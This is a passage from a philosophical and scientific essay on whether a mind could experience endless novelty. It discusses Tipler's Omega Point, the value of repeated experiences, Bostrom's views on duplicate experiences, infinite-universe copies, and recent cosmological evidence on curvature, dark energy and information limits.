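The different parts of the mind also have to stay in contact. In most collapsing universes, they would lose contact before the end because light would no longer have time to travel between them. Tipler argued that life could prevent this by spreading through the whole universe and steering its collapse, so that light could cross it first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. All histories would then end at a single point on the boundary of space and time, which Tipler called the *Omega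 Point*. He had previously argued, in *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), that only a closed universe with such an ending could contain a true universal Turing machine, with no limit on its memory. (Tipler also identified the Omega Point with God and predicted that it would resurrect the dead, but the argument about computation doesn't depend on this.)

It isn't clear that memory could grow in a shrinking universe. The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule objected that the Bekenstein bound falls to zero as the radius does, so the amount of information should too. In *Genesis*, Tipler replies that the bound can't apply in that form, because it would force the universe's entropy to decrease well before the end, violating the second law of thermodynamics. His reply gives a reason to doubt that the information must vanish, but it doesn't show that a mind could store more and more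 of it. His proposal also requires matter or radiation to have an endless supply of states at higher and higher energies, far beyond anything physicists have tested.

### What accelerating expansion did to the theory

If the universe keeps expanding, it will never reach an Omega Point. Tipler had predicted that a cosmological constant would cause a period of acceleration, but he expected it during the collapse. After astronomers found that the expansion is already accelerating, Tipler accepted that his theory would be false if the acceleration continued forever.

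Tipler responded by proposing that intelligent life will stop the universe's expansion from accelerating. He attributes the acceleration to the universe's excess of matter over antimatter. If future civilisations learn to convert ordinary matter completely into energy, they will use matter as fuel and reduce that excess. This is supposed to cancel the cosmological constant and let the universe collapse. But our descendants could reach only about 10 billion light years from here, so other civilisations would have to do the same everywhere else.

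Nobody knows how to convert matter in this way, and most cosmologists don't accept the supposed link between matter and the acceleration. Tipler thinks that a collapse must happen anyway, because black holes in a universe that expanded forever would evaporate and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. But Tipler acknowledges that other physicists have proposed many ways for the information to escape. If any of them is right, the information could survive without a collapse.

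### Machines that double their speed

A machine in a universe that doesn't collapse could also complete infinitely many steps in a finite time if it could keep speeding up. If the first step takes half a second, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the machine finishes infinitely many steps in one second. Speeding up doesn't guarantee new states, though. A lamp that turned on and off on this schedule would switch infinitely many times between the same two states.

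Nothing in the lamp's instructions determines whether it is on or off after one second. *Programming infinite machines* (Kutsenko, 2018) shows that a similar problem arises even if no part of the machine changes infinitely often. It describes a chain of computers, each half the size of the one before and twice as fast. Each computer starts the next one, waits for it to store a 0 or a 1, and then stores the opposite. The first computer ends up with 1 if the number of computers is even and 0 if it is odd. If the chain is infinite, the rules don't determine what the first computer stores. Tipler's universe avoids the lamp puzzle because time ends when the infinite series of steps does, so there is no later moment at which to look at the result.

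Kutsenko's chain would have unlimited memory as well as unlimited speed, but quantum mechanics rules it out because its parts would have to become smaller than atoms. A single machine that kept doubling its speed would reach the limit that its energy sets on steps per second. The 1.5 kg brain-sized machine would reach that limit after 169 steps if its first step took half a second and each later step took half as long as the one before.

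## Does repeating an experience add to it?

With enough energy, a mind with fixed memory could run forever, but it would eventually run out of new states and repeat old ones. It isn't obvious that the mind would gain anything from the repetition, or even that repeating an experience produces a second one.

### Finney, Adams and the endless loop

In May 2002, members of Extropians, a mailing list about using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, discussed whether a mind with finite memory could really live forever. Finney thought not, because such a mind would end up in a loop and couldn't tell whether it was living its life once or infinitely many times. In some versions of the Big Bang theory, the universe keeps starting again and is exactly the same every time. Finney found no comfort in living the same life each time.

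Curt Adams's randomiser would break the loop, but Finney replied that the mind would only jump between its old states, without remembering the order. He compared this to a resurrection in which you relive the days of your life in random order, and each day seems to be happening for the first time.

Samantha Atkins objected that nobody is the same when they repeat an experience. This is true of ordinary repetition, since someone who watches a film twice usually remembers some of it. But Sandberg pointed out that a looping mind returns to exactly the same state, memories included, so nothing could make the second time different.

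Finney also compared a looping mind to a history of the universe drawn on a sheet of paper, with the beginning at the bottom and the end at the top. If we bend the sheet into a cylinder so that the end meets the beginning, history seems to go round forever, but we have added nothing to the drawing. Finney thought that a looping mind likewise gains nothing by repeating itself.

With this analogy, Finney assumes the conclusion. On the cylinder, each event occurs only once, in a time that closes on itself. A machine looping in ordinary time is more like a long roll of paper printed repeatedly with the same picture. Each lap happens at a different time and uses its own energy, and an outside observer could count the laps. The mind can't count them, but that doesn't mean there is only one. There could be two identical headaches, yours and one on a distant planet, even if you couldn't know about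 the other.

Lee Corbin (2002) took the opposite view to Finney. He thought that value is mostly additive, so a program that can benefit from running at all benefits twice as much from running twice as often. He added that we may have lived these same lives before, and that learning this would hardly change how anyone lived. Damien Broderick thought the worry absurd except as a remote thought experiment, and suggested leaving it until we have lived for about 10^100 years. That is sensible practical advice, but it doesn't settle whether repeating the same experiences forever would count as living forever.

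### The Immortal's Dilemma

It seems that anyone who lives forever must either repeat the same experiences without remembering them or keep having new ones until they have changed so much that they may no longer be the same person. Some philosophers call this the Immortal's Dilemma.

A larger brain would only postpone the choice. Suppose, generously, that a brain had 100 trillion neurons, each with 100 trillion states that made a difference to experience. It would have about 10 to the power of 1.4 quadrillion possible states. After going through them all, its owner would have to repeat some or acquire a different kind of brain, and would later face the same choice.

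One reply is that people already change a great deal. A woman of 70 may have little in common with the girl she was at five, but few people would say the girl has ceased to exist. But in an endless life with endless novelty, the changes would have no limit. The woman might eventually become something with none of her memories, interests or senses. She might have no more reason to care about its future than about a stranger's, even if a long chain of small changes connected them.

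Another objection is that an endless life need not include every possible experience. The number 0.101001000100001..., in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, has infinitely many digits and never settles into a cycle, but it contains no 9s. In the same way, someone could live forever without finding out what it is like to be a bat. A mind with a fixed range of states still faces the dilemma, because leaving some states out only makes it repeat the others sooner.

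But there is a third option. The number never starts repeating, even though it uses only two digits, because they form longer and longer patterns. An immortal could likewise keep to familiar activities, such as walking, playing the piano and seeing friends, and combine them in ever longer patterns. They might remain recognisably the same person without ever repeating their life. But the longer patterns might not feel new. Someone who had heard every possible ten-hour piece of music might find little new in an eleven-hour piece, since it would be a ten-hour piece they knew followed by an hour of music they also knew.

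This option also requires growing memory, so it isn't open to a machine with fixed memory.

### Is a second lap worth having?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, imagines a universe that begins with a Big Bang, collapses, and then goes through exactly the same history again. He distinguishes four views of what the repetition would be worth. Here they are for a machine with a pleasant loop whose first lap has a value of 1:

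| View | Total value of two laps | Total value of endless laps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 1 | 1 |
| Linear value | 2 | Infinite |
| Diminishing returns | Between 1 and 2 | Finite or infinite |
| Loss of value | Less than 1 | Lower still, perhaps infinitely bad |

Finney's position is close to equal value, and Corbin's to linear value. The case for diminishing returns or loss of value is that rarity seems to matter. A second *Mona Lisa* would presumably make the first less valuable, and a billion of them would make each worth very little. But Schwitzgebel suspects this may only reflect how markets price scarce things.

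Schwitzgebel's main argument uses a goldfish that, unlike real ones, remembers only the last 30 seconds. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and each time it enjoys the same reeds and stones as if they were new. Schwitzgebel thinks that if we stopped the fish and explained that it had done all this before, it would still want to go on, and would be right to. Stopping it would deprive it of good experiences, however many laps it had already swum. He concludes that later laps have value, though perhaps less than the first.

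The total for an endless loop then depends on how fast the value falls. If each lap is worth half as much as the one before, the endless loop is worth only twice as much as the first lap. If the laps are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit.

But the fish's wish to continue is weak evidence that another lap would add anything. Explaining the situation to the fish would change its state, so its next lap would no longer be an exact repetition. If we stopped it without explaining, it would still want to go on, but it has had the same wish at the same point on every lap, so the wish can't be a response to how much another lap would add.

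The case that repeating an experience adds to it is stronger when the experience is painful. Suppose a machine repeats the same hour of agony. Hardly anyone would think it acceptable to leave the machine running after the first hour just because the later hours contain nothing new.

This is awkward for the philosopher Ben Bramble, who holds that purely repetitive pleasures add nothing to the value of a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that Bramble must either treat pleasure and pain in implausibly different ways or accept that a life of eternal pleasure could be no better than one of eternal suffering. Suppose two people have each had every pleasure and every pain they are capable of. From then on, one repeats only the pleasures and the other only the pains. If neither kind of repetition counts, their lives are equally good.

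### One experience or two?

Arguments about the value of a second lap usually take for granted that it contains a second experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, examines a similar assumption about two brains in exactly the same state. He calls the two possible views Duplication and Unification:

- **Duplication:** there are two experiences, which feel exactly the same.
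- **Unification:** there is only one experience, which both brains produce.

Whether the brains belong to one person or two is a separate question.

Bostrom supports Duplication mainly by pointing out what Unification would imply. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so added pain could not be a reason to object to it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of their tortured brain already existed elsewhere.

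Bostrom adds that, on Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has occurred elsewhere. This makes Unification sound stranger than it is, because a defender could say there is still an experience at 10:34 and your brain is one of the things producing it, so you wouldn't notice a gap. But this reply doesn't help with the torture case, because the torturer would still add nothing to the pain in the world.

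Bostrom found only one published defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps matching parts, one pair at a time, until the brains have changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would not cross the table at any point, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two experiences throughout, one at each end, whichever brain we say has moved.

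### Splitting a computer in half

If one computer has one experience and two computers can have two, there should be a point at which the second experience begins. Bostrom looks for that point by imagining a computer being split in half. The computer runs a conscious mind in a simulated world, so it needs no outside input.

1. Imagine a flat surface running lengthways through every wire and component, with no current crossing it.
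2. Slide a thin sheet of insulation into the computer along this surface.
3. Pull the two halves apart and adjust the power supply so that each runs at the original voltage and current.

We started with one computer and now have two, each running the whole program. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current could have flowed through the lower half instead. With the insulation in place, the two halves could behave differently.

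This conflicts with Maudlin's claim that systems with the same physical activity have the same experience. The insulation doesn't change where any current flows, so it should matter no more than removing the pinball machine's untouched pins. Someone who agrees with Maudlin could say there were already two experiences before the insulation went in. But we could have imagined a hundred surfaces instead of one, and it's hard to believe the computer therefore had a hundred experiences. Or they could say the second experience begins only when the halves move apart, but it's unclear why distance should matter once the halves can't affect each other.

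Bostrom also considers computers that are only partly split. If we double every basic component but rejoin the two paths after each one, no second mind appears, because a single component is too simple to have an experience. If the paths stay separate through a large enough part of the machine for long enough, the part of the experience produced there occurs twice.

Suppose each component of a computer gives the right output only 99% of the time. A program with 1,000 operations would then run without a mistake about once in every 23,000 attempts. A conscious program would need far more operations, but it too could run perfectly by luck. The computer would have the experience if its parts were fully reliable, but would only have imitated the program by chance if their outputs were completely random. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability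 in between, so he suggests that there could be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85.

A fraction of a pain would feel exactly like a whole one. There would be less pain only in the sense that one person with a headache is less pain than two people with identical headaches. Bostrom also considers the alternative that there is no definite answer to whether an unreliable computer has carried out the program. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, similarly argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a definite whole number. A fertilised egg develops gradually into a baby, and they think it unlikely that a conscious subject appears within a single nanosecond.

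### Applying both views to a looping machine

Suppose a closed machine has a loop that lasts an hour. If we extend Duplication from brains to laps, the machine has another experience on every lap, even though each lap feels the same, and its total amount of experience grows without limit. On Unification, all the laps together contain only an hour of experience, so switching the machine off after the first lap would not deprive it of any.

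Finney had raised a similar question in 1999, when he asked what it would mean to turn off one of two computers simulating the same intelligent being in lockstep. If Duplication is true, one of two streams of experience would end, whereas if Unification is true, the only stream would continue on the other computer.

Bostrom's paper discusses copies, not loops, but his reasons for counting two brains separately also apply to laps of a loop. A second hour of agony seems to be more agony, whether it happens in another machine or later in the same one. His insulation test gives the same answer, at least in one direction, because an engineer could interfere with the second lap without changing the first.

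So it is reasonable to count each lap as a separate experience. Finney could accept this and still deny that the loop is what he called "a true expansion of life", since an experience can be real without adding anything that someone wanted from immortality. He and Corbin would then disagree about what makes a long life worth having, which counting experiences can't settle.

### Copies in an infinite universe

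Experiences might repeat in space as well as in time. If space is infinite, there may be people far away whose brains are in the same state as yours. This could happen without the universe having a regular repeating pattern. Finney compared it to the string "141" recurring at irregular places in the digits of pi.

The physicists Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one*, argue that such copies exist. They divide space into regions the size of our observable universe. The theory of inflation, on which the early universe expanded extremely fast, usually implies that there are infinitely many such regions. They then argue that only finitely many histories are possible in each one:

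1. Divide a region's space and time into small cells.
2. In each cell, divide the possible values of every physical quantity into ranges.
3. A history is a list of which range each quantity is in, for every cell.
4. Quantum mechanics prevents us from making the cells and ranges as small as we like, because histories that are too similar interfere with each other and no longer count as separate alternatives.
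5. A finite region therefore has finitely many cells, each with finitely many options, so the number of histories is finite.

They estimate that the natural logarithm of this number is at most about 10^244, and below 10^150 if the cells are the size of atoms.

They also give a simpler argument for minds that work like digital computers. Such minds can carry out only finitely many operations in a finite region over a finite time, so they can have only finitely many sequences of thoughts. On the computational theory, this is enough for experiences to repeat, even if no two planets match atom for atom.

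With infinitely many regions and finitely many histories, the pigeonhole principle implies that at least one history occurs infinitely often, but not that ours does. If we roll a die forever, at least one number must come up infinitely often, but it needn't be three. If the rolls are independent and each has the same nonzero chance of a three, then threes will come up infinitely often with probability 1. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, make the corresponding assumption about regions of space and conclude that every history with a probability above zero occurs infinitely many times.

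*Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* reports the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that your nearest copy would be about 10 to the power of 10^29 metres away. The edge of the observable universe is only about 4 × 10^26 metres away.

### Would a life repeat exactly?

Garriga and Vilenkin admit that their argument is far from a rigorous proof. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, object both to it and to an earlier argument by George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit, who used classical physics. Positions and speeds vary continuously in classical physics, so there are more possible histories than planets, even if there are infinitely many planets. Every planet could therefore have its own history.

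This is a good objection to exact repetition, but a weaker one to near repetition. People's heights also vary continuously, yet among infinitely many people we would expect infinitely many to be within a millimetre of your height. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that even a near match has zero probability, because the histories close to ours fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities. That would follow only if probability were spread evenly over the space, but a total probability of 1 cannot be spread evenly over an infinite volume. They also argue that chaos makes similar histories diverge, but two histories could still match by chance for a limited period, such as a human lifetime.

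They argue that too many steps in Garriga and Vilenkin's argument are uncertain. Space may not be infinite, physicists disagree about the interpretation of quantum mechanics it uses, and it sets aside extreme conditions such as those inside black holes. They also argue that the number of possible histories might keep rising as the universe expands. This point matters less for a single life, because Garriga and Vilenkin's argument only requires that a region of fixed size have a finite number of possible histories over a fixed period.

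In *Is there paradox with infinite space?*, Coule accepts that there may be finitely many quantum states but thinks that human life is too complex to repeat. He estimates that the observable universe has about 10 to the power of 10^120 possible states. We could invent more games than that. One kind of cellular automaton, with ten colours and blocks of 1,000 cells, has 10 to the power of 10^1003 possible rules, and each rule could count as a different game.

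But nobody could play most of these games, because specifying one rule would generally take about 10^1003 digits, and Coule calculates that the visible universe can store only about 10^120 bits. Two lives can't differ in which game people are playing unless they also differ physically, so the number of possible games doesn't increase the number of possible lives. Coule also accepts that his number of rules is finite, and that repeats would eventually occur unless something else prevented them.

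On the computational theory, an experience can repeat without an exact physical copy. The stronger doubts are about whether space is infinite and whether events in distant regions are independent and follow the same probabilities.

### What distant copies would add

If the copies exist, every experience a human brain could have already occurs somewhere, so under Unification nothing we do can add any pain or pleasure. Bostrom takes this as a further reason to accept Duplication. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, Bruno Marchal called this argument "wishful thinking" and suggested that ethics could survive because some histories are rarer than others. Marchal is right that wanting our actions to matter doesn't establish how many experiences there are. But if an experience counts for more when more brains have it, his view is hard to tell apart from Duplication in practice.

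Bostrom has a better argument, which concerns how we use evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 K. In a large enough universe, a few astronomers will get 3.1 K because their instruments have failed. We normally trust our measurement because far more astronomers would get 2.7 K than 3.1 K if 2.7 K were the true temperature. On Unification, identical observations count only once, so the two readings would be about equally common experiences whatever the true temperature was, and our measurement would be almost no evidence of it.

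Duplication doesn't make our actions matter to the universe as a whole, however. Knobe and colleagues point out that if there is already infinite happiness, nobody can increase the total. Knutzen, in *Every History*, argues that whenever you help someone, some of your near-copies elsewhere choose not to, and your choice doesn't change the overall proportion. This argument doesn't require exact copies. But you can still make a difference here, and Knobe and colleagues note that many of our concerns are local. Someone who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, and that desire isn't satisfied because infinitely many people just like her are already jogging.

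An infinite universe could contain infinitely many copies of your experiences without making you immortal or even lengthening your life. Schwitzgebel doubts that a distant duplicate would be you, especially if it arose by chance with no causal connection to you.

Some of the copies would live longer than others. Garriga and Vilenkin mention that random fluctuations could in principle keep a civilisation supplied with energy after the stars had died. Surviving this way for long is extremely unlikely, but the probability is above zero for any finite time. In an infinite universe, some civilisation would therefore last for a trillion years, and another for a trillion trillion. It doesn't follow that any civilisation lasts forever, because every lifetime could be finite even if there were no longest one.

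## Is the universe finite, and in which sense?

How long a civilisation could last, and how much memory it could build, depends partly on whether the universe is finite. But that could mean four different things:

- Does space have a finite volume?
- Is the region that one machine could ever use finite?
- Will time come to an end?
- Can the universe be in only finitely many states?

The universe could be finite in one sense and infinite in another. Space could be infinite while accelerating expansion puts all but a finite part of it out of reach. Infinite space could also collapse everywhere at once, which would leave only a finite future. A finite space could expand forever, and a region with finitely many states could last forever by repeating them.

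In the online discussion *The size of the universe*, Resch (2020) listed three ways reality might be infinite. Space might go on forever, new big bangs might keep happening, or there might be endlessly many universes with different laws. All three concern how much exists, but a machine's memory depends on how much of that the machine can use.

### Does space go on forever?

Astronomers can measure whether space is curved. The angles of a very large triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees in flat space, more in positively curved space, and less in negatively curved space. If space has the same positive curvature everywhere, it must be finite, like the surface of a ball. Flat or negatively curved space could be either finite or infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) describes the belief that it must be infinite as a misconception.

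Some old video games take place in a flat, finite space with no edges. A spaceship that flies off the right side of the screen reappears on the left, and one that flies off the top reappears at the bottom. Three-dimensional space could work the same way. Flat space has 18 possible topologies, or ways of joining up with itself, and ten of them are finite in every direction. Einstein's equations don't determine which is right, because they describe how space behaves near each point, not how distant parts connect.

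If space joined up with itself over a short enough distance, light from one galaxy could reach us by several routes, and we would see that galaxy in several places. We would also see matching patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Searches over three decades have found no definite sign of either. But Copi and colleagues point out that these searches exclude only some topologies, sizes and positions for the observer. If light needed a trillion years to go round the universe, none would have had time to reach us by a second route. Future surveys could look for subtler statistical traces, which might be detectable even if the universe is larger than the part we can see.

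The evidence on curvature is mixed. Cosmologists describe curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is zero for flat space, negative for positively curved ("closed") space and positive for negatively curved ("open") space. They measure the strength of evidence in standard deviations, written σ. By chance alone, a result at least 2σ from the expected value occurs about 1 time in 20, and one at least 3σ away about 1 time in 370.

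Data from the Planck satellite once favoured a closed universe by more than 3σ. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) calls this result "the historical outlier", since other surveys are compatible with flat space. More recent combinations of data slightly favour an open universe. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combined observations of the microwave background, including new ones from the South Pole Telescope, with a map of galaxies and found Ω_K = 0.0027 ± 0.0012, which it reports as 2.5σ from flat.

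Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, left out the microwave background and made fewer assumptions about how the universe has expanded. They obtained curvature values between 0.22 and 0.33, depending on which collection of exploding stars they used, with flat space about 2σ away. Both the values and their margins of error are around a hundred times larger than those from the South Pole Telescope. The two analyses also rely on the same galaxy survey, so they aren't independent hints. When Turner and colleagues left out the nearer exploding stars, the preference for an open universe weakened, and for one collection it disappeared.

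Even if the universe is closed, it must be very large. With Ω_K at −0.002, for example, it would have well over a thousand times the volume of the part we can see.

Observations might one day show that space is finite, either by finding positive curvature (if the curvature is the same everywhere) or by finding that space loops back on itself. They could never show that space is infinite, because the loop could always be too long for us to detect.

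### Why infinite space doesn't give a machine infinite memory

Suppose space is infinite and contains infinitely many memory chips. A machine can use a chip only if it can send a signal to it and get an answer back. Here, a mind is *connected* if its parts can keep exchanging signals. If the chips can't communicate, they could form infinitely many small machines but not one machine with infinite memory.

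Even in a universe without dark energy, a connected machine that started small would have finite memory at every moment, though that memory could grow without bound. Nothing travels faster than light, so after a million years the machine could have spread at most a million light years from where it began. A region of that size contains a finite amount of matter.

Constant dark energy imposes a stricter limit. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much one civilisation could ever process if the expansion keeps accelerating. In their simplest model, the cosmic horizon is about 14 billion light years away. But a machine sent out today at almost the speed of light must also get a signal home, so its destination can be at most 7 billion light years away.

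Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Send out machines in every direction to convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Half the distance to the horizon encloses an eighth of the volume.
2. The radiation loses energy on the way because space is expanding. On average only an eighth arrives, so the civilisation collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon.
3. This comes to about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Allowing for the matter that slows the expansion today would roughly double it, but Krauss and Starkman use the simpler figure.
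4. At the minimum temperature set by the horizon's faint radiation, processing one bit costs at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules.
5. Dividing the total energy by the cost per bit gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

The maximum entropy of the collected energy gives the same figure, so that figure also limits how much information the civilisation could store. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would reach the limit within about 600 years.

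The machines could avoid the losses in step 2 by computing where they are and sending home only the results, but their time would be limited. A machine that travelled 3.5 billion light years, as measured today, would have about 15 billion years to work before it could no longer send results home. Krauss and Starkman found that this arrangement would allow only about a sixth as much computation as collecting the energy at home.

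The limit is enormous by human standards. If, as Dyson estimated, each moment of human experience takes about 10^23 bits, the energy would be enough for around 10^97 moments. But a mind in an accelerating universe would still run out of energy long before a large memory ran out of new states. If the mind processed one bit at each step, it would need about 400 bits of memory to be in a different state at every one of its 1.35 × 10^120 steps.

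The exception would be the ideal reversible machine described earlier, if it could survive the horizon's radiation, though it would eventually repeat itself.

### Will the expansion keep accelerating?

Krauss and Starkman's figure assumes that dark energy is constant. Cosmologists test this by measuring w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. As space expands, the density stays the same if w is exactly −1, falls if w is greater than −1, and rises if w is less than −1.

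*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. Astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding by measuring how large this distance appears at different times in the past.

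DESI's measurements, combined with the microwave background, favoured changing dark energy over constant dark energy by 3.1σ, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. Astronomers can estimate the true brightness of exploding stars called type Ia supernovae, and so their distance. Adding supernova data changed the result to 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the collection of supernovae.

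Later work brought these figures closer together. Researchers recalibrated the collection behind the 4.2σ result and corrected its treatment of dust, which lowered the figure to 3.2σ. Better estimates of the masses of the supernovae's galaxies moved the other two figures to 3.2σ and 3.4σ. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then merged two of the collections into one of 2,884 likely supernovae. Combined with the other data, the merged collection favoured dark energy that changes over time, at a significance of 3.3σ.

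Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, checked whether the evidence for changing dark energy depended on any single kind of data. They used six years of data from the Dark Energy Survey, including how gravity bends the light of distant galaxies. The survey alone gave 2.2σ, and adding DESI and the microwave background gave 3.0σ. Leaving out one kind of data at a time gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. Without supernovae it was 2.6σ, so errors in measuring supernova brightness can't explain the whole effect.

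If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result as extreme as 3.3σ about one time in a thousand. That doesn't mean dark energy is 99.9% likely to be changing. Camilleri and colleagues also made a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, and found only a weak preference for changing dark energy. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reasonably describes the evidence as "a dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery".

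More evidence should arrive in 2027, when DESI's analysis of its full five-year survey is due. The Euclid space mission released images and catalogues in November 2026, but according to Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, the data products needed to test cosmological theories will not follow until June 2027.

### From a changing past to an endless future

Even a conclusive result wouldn't tell us what happens in the end. Cosmologists fit the data with the formula

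w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. The best values from Camilleri and colleagues are w_0 = −0.861 and w_a = −0.60. On these values, dark energy was densest when the universe was about three-quarters of its present size, and it has thinned by about 5% since then. If we extend the formula into the future, w reaches −0.26 when the universe has doubled in size, and by then the expansion is no longer speeding up.

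But the formula is only a convenient way to describe the past. No law says that w must keep following a straight line, and very different futures could fit the same observations:

- Dark energy could fade towards zero. The universe would keep expanding, but more gently, and if the acceleration ended for good there would be no cosmic horizon.
- It could level off at a lower density. The universe would then accelerate forever, just as with a constant.
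- It could become negative and pull space together, so that the universe eventually collapsed. Science Times' *Weakening Dark Energy and DESI Galaxy Maps* (2026) describes this as the more dramatic outcome, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility".

If dark energy weakened but then settled at a hundredth of its present density, the horizon would be ten times as far away and its area a hundred times as large. A mind would have more room, but still a finite amount. Weakening dark energy makes endless novelty possible only if it keeps weakening quickly enough.

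Whether the universe eventually collapses also depends on the shape of space. As a closed universe expands, the effect of its curvature fades more slowly than that of its matter. If dark energy also faded faster than curvature, curvature would eventually dominate and the universe would collapse. A flat, infinite universe would also collapse if dark energy became sufficiently negative.

### Could the universe have only finitely many states?

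The entropy of a black hole is a quarter of its surface area, measured in squares about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres across. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* explains how this formula links the information in a region to the area of the surface around it. For a surface at the cosmic horizon, the formula gives roughly 10^122 bits, or about 2 to the power of 10^122 states.

If dark energy is constant, the horizon settles at a fixed size. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* therefore treats the horizon's entropy as an absolute limit on the information in such a universe. If that is correct, everything within our horizon has finitely many states, even if time never ends. Given enough time, it would come arbitrarily close to states it had already been in.

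This is a conjecture. Physicists worked out the formula for black holes, which we can study from outside, but the cosmic horizon surrounds us and is in a different place for every observer. Nobody has shown that its area gives the number of states the universe could be in, or that we can ignore whatever lies beyond it. Krauss and Starkman's limit is about a hundred times lower because it includes only what a civilisation could collect and use.

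The conjecture also does not imply a permanent limit if the horizon keeps growing. *The problem of what exists* notes that as the universe ages and the horizon takes in more space, its information capacity rises. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* estimates that the limit grows with the square of time, so a universe twice as old could hold four times as much information. The information in the region as a whole could then grow without bound, but a mind would still have to find a way to use it.

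### How many states does a closed universe have?

A separate debate concerns closed universes, which here means universes whose space is finite and has no edge, including a flat one like the video game. A system's Hilbert space is the mathematical space of its possible quantum states, and the dimension of that space is the number of states that a measurement can perfectly distinguish. One quantum bit has a dimension of 2, and ten have a dimension of 1,024. Several calculations suggest that a closed universe has a dimension of 1, which would mean it has only one possible state.

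Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, review three arguments for this. One uses a table of overlaps, in which 1 means that two states are identical and 0 means that they are perfectly distinguishable. Here are the tables for two distinguishable states and for a single state listed twice:

| | Two different states | One state listed twice |
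|---|---|---|
| Overlaps | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | 1, 1 / 1, 1 |
| Sum of the diagonal, squared | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the diagonal after multiplying the table by itself | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows agree only when the list contains one state. Physicists can calculate both numbers for a closed universe by adding up contributions from many possible shapes of spacetime. The numbers always agree, however different the states on the list seemed to be.

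This clearly conflicts with experience, since we can distinguish many states of the world. Harlow and colleagues take the result to mean that a closed universe can have no outside observer. They propose a new rule for calculating what an observer inside the universe would find. Under this rule, an observer with entropy S can distinguish roughly e^S states. The rule is approximate, but for a human the errors would be only about e^(−10^24).

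On this proposal, an observer with more entropy has access to more states. But an observer can't grow without limit, because its gravity would eventually make the universe collapse. If that holds for our universe and space is finite, a mind's memory would have a maximum regardless of how dark energy behaves. The limit wouldn't affect an observer of human size, who would still have about e^(10^24) states available.

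Other physicists doubt parts of this account. *On observers in holographic maps* (2025) compares two rules for including an observer and finds that they give different dimensions for the same universe. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) objects that the number of accessible states shouldn't depend on a "seemingly ad hoc observer entropy". Some physicists reject the assumptions behind the one-state result.

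Geng (2026), in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, reports an emerging consensus that, if the one-state result is correct, including an observer can avoid it. Uneven features of the universe, such as the arrangement of its galaxies, can serve as the observer by providing rulers and clocks for describing everything else, so no mind or measuring device is needed. Geng shows that entanglement (a quantum link between separate systems) can also serve as the observer. In Geng's example, a closed universe with negatively curved space has many states because it is entangled with a separate system without gravity. We don't know whether our universe is entangled with anything outside it, so we can't infer from this example how many states ours has.

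### What one connected mind could have

| Case | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy stays constant | At most about 10^120 bits | Clocks could run forever, but the mind's energy would run out after it had processed about 10^120 bits |
| Dark energy weakens towards zero | Finite at every moment, but perhaps unbounded if the mind can keep growing | Clocks could run forever, and so might experience if Dyson's scheme works |
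| The universe collapses | Limited, unless the mind could use ever higher energies near the end | Clocks stop after a finite time, and experience is finite too unless the mind could think faster and faster without limit |

The table leaves out the possibility that dark energy grows denser. Krauss and Starkman found that a mind would then have much less than if the density stayed constant.

The entries for weakening dark energy are the least certain. The disappearance of the cosmic horizon would remove one obstacle, but some of the earlier objections to Dyson's scheme don't depend on dark energy. The entries for a collapse assume that Tipler's proposal is unlikely to work.

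### How should we reason when we don't know?

Observations can rule out particular theories of dark energy, but they can't show that anything will last forever. A universe that collapses in a trillion trillion years could look exactly like one that never does. Our expectations about the distant future therefore depend on which physical theory we find most plausible, and a new theory could change them without any new data.

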